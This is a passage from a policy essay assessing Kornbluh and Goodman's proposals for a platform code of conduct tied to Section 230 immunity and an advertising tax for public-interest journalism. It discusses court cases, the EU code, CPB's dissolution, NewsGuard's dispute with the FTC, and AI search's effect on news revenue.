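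Kornbluh and Goodman warn in the roadmap that there is "no underlying liability for disinformation". They say this to argue against broad cuts to Section 230, but it also weakens the penalty meant to enforce their own code. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who testified alongside Kornbluh in 2021, gave the best answer to this problem. She told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that even plaintiffs who lose can force companies to hand over documents, and that hardly any other industry has comparable protection from lawsuits.

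Congress could also fill the gap by adopting another proposal in the roadmap, a law that would make it illegal to use deception to keep people from voting and require large platforms to help prevent such deception. If that law let individuals sue, the Milwaukee voter would have a claim.

FTC enforcement fits the offence better than removing immunity, because it punishes the platform for breaking its promise. Courts have shown some sympathy for this approach. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not stop families from suing YOLO, an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask bullies and allegedly never did. However, a company can avoid such cases by promising less. Meta, for example, announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and a commitment can't be enforced once the company has withdrawn it. Conditional immunity would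 at least give platforms a reason to keep making promises.

### Practices or content?

Kornbluh and Goodman describe the code as covering "practices, not content", and several of its items fit that description. An official could check, without judging any post, whether a platform hears appeals on time, follows research ethics when it experiments on users, or stops ranking posts mainly by engagement.

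Other items are about content. Scientific and health bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO) would guide the definition of sound science. The roadmap appeared in March 2020. On 28 March, the WHO tweeted that the coronavirus was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A platform that deferred to the WHO might have suppressed accurate posts about airborne spread.

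Search results would also have to avoid favouring climate disinformation, vaccine misinformation and white supremacists. Platforms would white-list independent news outlets that follow journalistic standards and display them prominently without making them buy advertisements. To check compliance, someone would have to decide which claims about the climate are false and which outlets deserve promotion.

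The defence is that private parties would make these decisions. Kornbluh and Goodman acknowledge that the code would cover matters on which the First Amendment limits the government. Platforms may lawfully defer to the WHO, and in a pandemic they have to rely on somebody, but they would not be choosing freely if their immunity depended on it. Techdirt's *In Content Moderation Cases, Supreme Court Says ‘Try Again’* (2024) read the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision as making clear that websites have a First Amendment right to moderate as they see fit, and American courts generally do not let the government withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The code would be much safer legally if immunity depended only on items such as appeals and audits, and the rest stayed voluntary.

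### Cartels, amplification and government pressure

Evelyn Douek, a scholar of online speech, raised a different problem in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, which appeared a month before the roadmap. When platforms coordinate on what to remove, a mistake by one spreads to all, and outsiders struggle to tell who made it. Her main example was the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The database stores digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that member companies can recognise copies.

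Kornbluh and Goodman want to expand that database to cover white nationalism and add a list of radicalising sites. Platforms would refuse content and links from the listed sites. They would also have to share information on violent extremism with each other and with government agencies, through a network that gives approved employees access to classified details. The public would learn of foreign interference in elections, and platforms would notify users who had interacted with it.

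Kornbluh and Goodman's proposals partly answer Douek. Public removal logs, appeals and the involvement of civil society would make a shared mistake easier to find and correct. Sharing classified information would make this harder, because users cannot appeal against evidence they are not allowed to see. Moving to a rival service would not help someone whose site every platform had agreed to block.

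Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, challenged the idea that regulating how widely posts spread avoids the problems of regulating speech. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), she argued that a law against amplifying lawful posts burdens speech much as a ban does, and that platforms facing liability would suppress anything risky.

Her argument applies directly to a proposal in Just Security's *Ignore Trump’s Twitter Tantrum Executive Order and Address Disinformation Instead*, a 2020 essay whose proposals are much the same as the roadmap's. Trump had spread a false claim that the television host Joe Scarborough was involved in the death of a former staff member. The essay suggests that the staff member's family might sue Twitter once the tweet had spread widely enough to raise a presumption of harm. A reach threshold would spare platforms from checking every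 minor post, but they cannot quickly tell which viral accusations are false, so they would have a strong incentive to slow all of them. The best reply to Keller is to use limits that apply regardless of what a post says, such as a pause for every post at the same circulation. Keller also regarded limits of this kind as more defensible.

Republican senators pressed the third objection at the 2021 hearing. Ron Johnson asked who could be the "unbiased arbiter of truth" and doubted that one existed. Mitt Romney pointed out that newspapers and television channels also chase audiences and show bias, and that Congress does not rewrite their choices. Kornbluh agreed that the government should not decide what is true. She replied that older media had ownership limits, mastheads and sponsorship rules that let audiences know who was speaking, and Romney said he favoured moving towards transparency.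 Her answer supports labels and disclosure, but it does not justify enforcing a code on what platforms must demote.

Critics on the right later sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their case in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and did not rule on whether officials had gone too far. Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings* (2024) nevertheless celebrated the decision as a defeat for conspiracy theorists.

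Kornbluh had denounced government pressure on platforms to moderate less. In May 2020, after Twitter fact-checked him, Trump signed an executive order on Section 230. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), the order said that a service that edited users' content could lose its immunity unless it acted in "good faith", a reading that contradicted a large body of case law. Trump also wanted the FTC to examine whether platforms were following their own terms of service. Kornbluh called the order a more brazen assault on the First Amendment than Richard Nixon's attempt to intimidate CBS and the *Washington Post*, and objected that Trump had threatened to replace the FTC's chair for failing to act on it.

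Yet her later plan also relied on the FTC to police terms of service. She could fairly answer that investigating a broken promise differs from punishing a political opinion, but in practice an official can present either as the other. Joe Biden revoked Trump's order in 2021, but the FTC kept its consumer protection powers. In February 2025 the agency's new leadership opened an inquiry into "censorship" by technology platforms and asked whether they had misled users about their moderation.

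### The European code

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement that Facebook, Google and Twitter signed. A stronger version in 2022 had 44 commitments, including cutting off advertising money to disinformation sites, working with fact-checkers and giving data to researchers. The Commission could not stop Twitter from leaving in May 2023.

Since July 2025 the text has been a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Signing is still voluntary, but platforms that sign face yearly outside audits. The Commission can use compliance with the code as a benchmark when judging whether a very large platform is meeting its legal duty to reduce risks to society. A company that fails in that duty faces a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

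This is close to Kornbluh and Goodman's proposal for a negotiated code, independent monitoring and a public enforcer. The main difference is the penalty. A platform that ignores the European code does not become liable for its users' posts, so the problem of the Milwaukee voter and the county clerk does not arise. A fine can also be proportionate to the failure, which is not possible with the all-or-nothing loss of immunity.

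Companies in Europe can still promise less. In January 2025, before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. Companies still have a legal duty to reduce risks, but the Commission has to prove a breach without a specific promise to cite.

### Section 230 in late 2026

Section 230 is still in force, but its opponents in Congress now favour the repeal that Kornbluh and Goodman rejected. In December 2025, ten senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which was sent to the Commerce Committee. The bill would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to a release from Senator Dick Durbin's office, *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). The Epoch Times described a House bill from Harriet Hageman that would end the immunity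 sooner, at the close of 2026. Experts told The Washington Times (2026) that repeal would lead platforms either to censor too much or to give up moderation, much as Kornbluh had feared in 2022.

The STOP CSAM Act, a narrower bill, has better prospects. It would let victims sue platforms that knowingly host child sexual abuse material, as Medill News Service reported, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. Like the 2019 claw-back, it covers content that is already illegal and that the platform knows about. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), published on 17 November, reported that senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

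Courts have acted faster than Congress on platforms' legal immunity. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a ten-year-old was the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable in cases that prompted Durbin to renew his call for repeal, according to MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026). Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn the California verdict, which concerned harm to a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, the company argued that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform.

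In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses it immunity. The judges treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value was in ending baseless cases early. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that the ruling would hurt small services as well as large ones.

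These cases target the design of platforms, as Kornbluh and Goodman wanted, and they may give plaintiffs the documents that Franks hoped for. But the juries are setting standards one case at a time, without a code that specifies what companies should have done. Kornbluh warned in 2022 that this process would be slow and uncertain.

### From platforms to AI companies

In her November 2026 newsletter, Kornbluh applies the argument about old duties and new gatekeepers to AI. She compares AI companies with Uber, which denied employing drivers, and with platforms, which denied being publishers. Each claimed to be a new kind of business that existing rules did not cover. She wants governments to adapt the tools they have used to hold industries from cars to banking accountable. She also quotes Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, who has called for an AI regulator modelled on the Nuclear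 Regulatory Commission.

That would be a much stronger body than the one in the roadmap, because nuclear operators need a licence before they can run a plant. The newsletter mentions neither a negotiated code nor Section 230. Threatening to remove immunity would probably put less pressure on AI companies, since the law protects services from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Kornbluh also describes Washington as captured by a few technology magnates, which makes it harder to secure any new regulator's independence than it seemed in 2019.

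## Taxing advertising to pay for public-interest journalism

Kornbluh and Goodman want to tax the advertising revenue of large platforms and spend the money on noncommercial news. Labels and codes of conduct can help readers find good reporting only if someone has paid for it. They call news a public good, an economists' term for something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Residents who never read the local paper still benefit if its reporters keep the council honest. In 2020, Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that municipal borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed, a cost that every local taxpayer bears.

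### The decline of local news

In 2019 Kornbluh and Goodman reported that newsroom employment had fallen by 45 percent between 2004 and 2017, a Pew Research Center figure that covers only newspapers. Pew found a fall of 23 percent across newspapers, broadcasters and news websites between 2008 and 2017. More than 1,800 local papers closed between 2004 and the roadmap's publication.

The decline has continued. Researchers at Northwestern University reported in 2025 that the United States had lost almost 40 percent of its newspapers in two decades, including 136 in the previous year, and that 213 counties had no local news source.

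Kornbluh and Goodman blame platforms for taking the advertising revenue that used to pay for reporting, but Craigslist and specialist job and property sites had already taken much of the classified advertising. They call the levy a "Superfund-type" tax, after the American programme that taxed chemical and oil companies to clean up toxic sites. The comparison fits disinformation better than lost advertising, because winning customers with cheaper, better-aimed advertisements is not comparable to pollution. The argument for funding journalism as a public good is sounder, because it holds regardless of who took the revenue.

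### From the tax to the newsroom

Under the roadmap, the revenue would go to an independent nonprofit modelled on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to public stations. Alternatively, citizens would get vouchers to spend on news organisations of their choice. The money could also support fact-checkers, media literacy and voting information.

Paying for reporting does not guarantee an audience. Kornbluh and Goodman point out that public television got reserved airwaves as well as funding, and that cable companies had to carry its stations. As an online equivalent, they propose that platforms commit to featuring public-interest journalism and that public money fund infrastructure. Libraries, universities and public broadcasters would become customers for nonprofit cloud storage, search tools and systems for choosing what appears in a feed. The roadmap compares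 these services to the transmitters and satellite links that CPB money used to pay for.

In *Civic Information Architecture* (2026), Ethan Zuckerman, whose earlier work on digital public infrastructure the roadmap cites, describes promising experiments with online spaces that local communities control, and growing interest in decentralised networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky. But few people will look for council news on a service their neighbours do not use, so such services probably cannot replace prominence on the large platforms for some time.

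The roadmap does not set a tax rate. In 2019, the advocacy group Free Press proposed a rate of 2 percent for companies with more than $200 million a year in digital advertising revenue. American digital advertising brought in about $259 billion in 2024, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and 2 percent of that is about $5.2 billion. The exemption for smaller companies would reduce the total somewhat, but a few large companies take most of the revenue.

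Congress's last annual appropriation for CPB, which it later cancelled, was $535 million. The tax would raise $5.2 billion, nearly ten times as much, so a rate of about 0.2 percent could have replaced the federal money. If the $5.2 billion were split into vouchers, each adult would get roughly $19. A 2019 University of Chicago report that Goodman co-wrote suggested $50 vouchers, which would cost about $13 billion a year and require a tax of around 5 percent.

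Vouchers would keep officials from choosing between outlets, but many people might not use them. Seattle gives residents vouchers to donate to political candidates, and fewer than one in ten used them in 2021. If news vouchers were used as rarely, the most politically engaged citizens would direct most of the money. Residents of a county with no newspaper would also have no local outlet to spend them on, so a grant-making body would still have to help start new ones.

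### Who would end up paying

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in 2021, to fund schools. The rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue, from 2.5 to 10 percent. A county judge struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling the next year because the companies that sued had skipped the state's own appeals process. They then took their objections to the Maryland Tax Court.

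One of their main arguments is that the tax violates a federal law against discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce. That law would not constrain Congress, but a federal tax might face a different legal obstacle. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, and platforms would surely argue that a tax with a high revenue threshold singles them out in the same way. A tax on all advertising sales would be easier to defend in court, but the newspapers it was meant to help would also have to pay it.

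Maryland also tried to stop companies from adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that this part of the law violated the First Amendment, because it kept companies from telling customers about the tax. Platforms do pass such taxes on to advertisers. After Britain introduced a digital tax of 2 percent and Austria one of 5 percent, Google added matching fees to the bills for advertisements shown in those countries.

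A tax that advertisers end up paying would still raise money for journalism, but it would undermine the idea of making platforms pay for the damage they cause, since a plumber who advertises on Facebook would bear some of the cost. Kornbluh and Goodman also hope the tax will discourage a business model built on personal data, but a 2 percent surcharge is unlikely to do that. A much higher rate might, but the fund would then shrink as platforms moved away from that model.

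### The closure of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

The roadmap modeled its independent funder on CPB, which no longer exists. The Carnegie Commission, whose report led to CPB's creation, wanted to fund it with a tax on television sets so that the money would not depend on annual votes in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026), Congress chose ordinary appropriations instead. From 1975 it approved them two years ahead to keep budget fights from influencing programming decisions.

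In April 2025 the White House tried to dismiss three of CPB's five remaining directors, which would have left too few to hold a valid vote. On 1 May Donald Trump accused NPR and PBS, the national public radio and television networks, of bias and ordered CPB and all federal agencies to stop funding them. In July Congress cancelled nearly $1.1 billion, which according to Fortune (2025) was all the money CPB was due to receive over the next two budget years.

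CPB's directors voted in December to dissolve it rather than keep an empty organisation alive in the hope of a friendlier Congress, and announced the decision on 5 January 2026. CJR's *What the Dissolution of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting Means* (2026) quotes CPB as fearing that a dormant body could become "vulnerable to future political manipulation or misuse". Josh Shepperd, a historian of public broadcasting, told the magazine that a board of Trump loyalists could have turned CPB into state media.

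In March 2026 a federal judge, Randolph Moss, ruled that Trump's order was unconstitutional. The administration had argued that the government may choose which speech to fund, as Radio Ink's *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s ‘Unconstitutional’ NPR Funding Cuts* reports. Moss ruled that the government may not use funding to punish NPR and PBS for their views. But the ruling left Congress's cut in place, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump executive order targeting NPR, PBS is unconstitutional, judge rules*, and the First Amendment does not require Congress to keep funding broadcasters.

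The stations have survived better than many people feared. CPB's station grants made up 10.6 percent of public television's revenue in the 2024 budget year and 6 percent of public radio's, and donations rose after the cut. Folkenflik (2026), in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, reported that Lori Walsh, a South Dakota presenter who lost her job and programme, later returned as a podcaster thanks to listeners' donations. Stations in rural and tribal areas are in the most danger, because many relied on CPB for more than half their budgets and have fewer wealthy listeners to ask for donations. PBS cut its own budget by 21 percent.

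A dedicated tax would have made CPB harder to defund, but Congress could still have let the tax lapse. The Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not reinstate them until the 2020s. The Congressional Research Service also notes that revenue from a dedicated tax varies from year to year and that Congress would lose some oversight.

Shepperd mentions an endowment like the Smithsonian's as another option, and it may be the better way to avoid CPB's fate. If a fund could safely spend 4 percent of its value each year, it would need about $13.4 billion to match CPB's old appropriation. The 2 percent tax would raise that in just over two and a half years. Congress could then repeal the tax without closing the fund, provided the money belonged to a private body whose directors the president did not appoint.

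### Who counts as a news outlet

Only outlets that follow journalistic practices would qualify for money. Kornbluh and Goodman suggest that private organisations such as NewsGuard and the Trust Project check which outlets do. They admitted in 2019 that deciding who is eligible would be messy but said it was not impossible.

A test based on practices is fairer than one based on opinions, but it would admit some outlets that Kornbluh and Goodman probably did not have in mind. Fox News might pass, given its NewsGuard rating, and viewers could then send it their vouchers unless the scheme excluded commercial companies. A trojan horse site could add a masthead and a corrections page in an afternoon. A reporter working alone in a small town might do honest work but never get a rating.

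New York State uses a cruder test that is harder to fake. Since 2025 it has given local news businesses a tax credit for half of the first $50,000 of a journalist's pay, up to a statewide limit of $30 million a year. The state must still define a news business, but it doesn't have to judge the quality of the journalism.

Relying on private raters also exposes them to political attack. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard about its ratings, methods and communications, saying it was investigating whether the advertising industry had conspired to boycott certain media. NewsGuard (2026) sued in February, arguing that the demand was meant to "burden and bleed" the company. It says the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, considers its ratings biased against conservatives. The FTC denied retaliating.

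The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, after settling with the advertising groups Dentsu, Publicis and WPP. Those settlements may harm NewsGuard more than the demand did. According to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*, they restrict the groups from directing advertising based on whether publishers meet journalistic standards "established or set by a third party". An earlier order, which let the advertising company Omnicom buy a rival, contains a similar condition.

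An agreement among competitors to withhold advertising from a publisher could be an antitrust problem. But these terms also restrict what each company may decide by itself, and they discourage the use of the kind of rating that the roadmap would rely on to distribute public money. NewsGuard is still fighting the Omnicom condition. A judge found no irreparable harm and refused to suspend the condition while the case continues. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that an appeals panel questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October about what harm the company had suffered.

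If public money depended on a rating, the rater would face pressure from both political parties, and an outlet that received a failing rating could plausibly sue the government for censoring it through the rater. A fund could reduce these risks by accepting a passing rating from any one of several raters and letting rejected outlets appeal.

### New Jersey's small experiment

The closest American experiment to this proposal is the New Jersey Civic Information Consortium. The state had received $332 million for giving up the broadcast spectrum of two public television stations, and campaigners wanted part of the money spent on local news. A 2018 law created the consortium as a nonprofit to make grants in partnership with the state's universities. Elected officials appoint only a minority of its board.

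Kornbluh and Goodman say in the essay that New Jersey had decided to give $5 million. In the roadmap, they say it had recently provided $2 million, but they cite an article whose headline gives the figure as $5 million. The 2018 state budget included the $5 million, but the state did not release it. The $2 million reflects a later, reduced commitment. The consortium began with $500,000 in the 2021 budget year.

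It made its first grants that year, of up to $35,000 each, and the state later raised its budget to $3 million a year. Grantees have included the Trenton Journal and a community news service in Bloomfield. National raters rarely examine small local outlets like these, but a board that knows the state can judge them directly.

The results are weak evidence of what a national fund would achieve. New Jersey's $3 million comes to about 32 cents per resident, while a 2 percent federal tax would raise about $15 per American. The board also picked the applicants it thought most promising, so their success cannot be credited to the grants alone. A better evaluation would award grants at random among qualified applicants and compare what residents of towns with and without grants know about their local government. New Jersey's board was well designed, but it could do nothing for two years while the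 state withheld its budget, and a national fund could face the same problem.

### Making platforms pay publishers directly

Australia and Canada instead pushed platforms to pay news publishers directly, which needs no public fund. Under Australia's 2021 law, platforms could be forced into arbitration if they did not reach deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news in the country for about a week, then restored it after the government amended the law. Google and Facebook then signed deals worth an estimated A$200 million or more a year. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals.

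In Canada, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023 to avoid a similar law, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets lost about 85 percent of their engagement on the two Meta platforms. Some local outlets had few other ways to reach readers.

Bargaining laws let publishers and platforms settle the price without officials choosing who deserves support. But they tend to favour large publishers with good lawyers, and the terms are often secret. They also make payment depend on carrying news, so a platform can avoid paying by dropping it. An advertising tax avoids this problem because Meta would owe the same amount whether or not it showed news. Australia moved in this direction in December 2024, when its government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by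 paying publishers.

### When AI answers replace search

Zuckerman also identifies the shift from search engines to AI as a newer threat to journalism's finances. Search engines send readers to publishers' sites, where they may see an advertisement or subscribe, but an AI system can answer a reader's question without sending them there. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15 percent when it did not.

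An advertising tax would still collect money when Google sells an advertisement next to its summary and the publisher gets no visit, whereas a law that charges for links would collect less as links disappear. If Congress defined digital advertising broadly enough, the tax would also cover chatbots that carry advertisements, as ChatGPT began to do in early 2026. But it would raise nothing from the subscription fees of readers who pay for a chatbot and ask it about the news.

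Congress could extend the tax to AI subscriptions, but these don't depend on targeting users or keeping them scrolling, which were part of the original case for the tax. AI companies could also pay publishers to license their work. They have a stronger reason to do so than Facebook had, because they need up-to-date, accurate text to answer questions about current events, and several have signed contracts with large news groups. A weekly paper in a rural county has much less to sell them, so it would still need money from a public fund.
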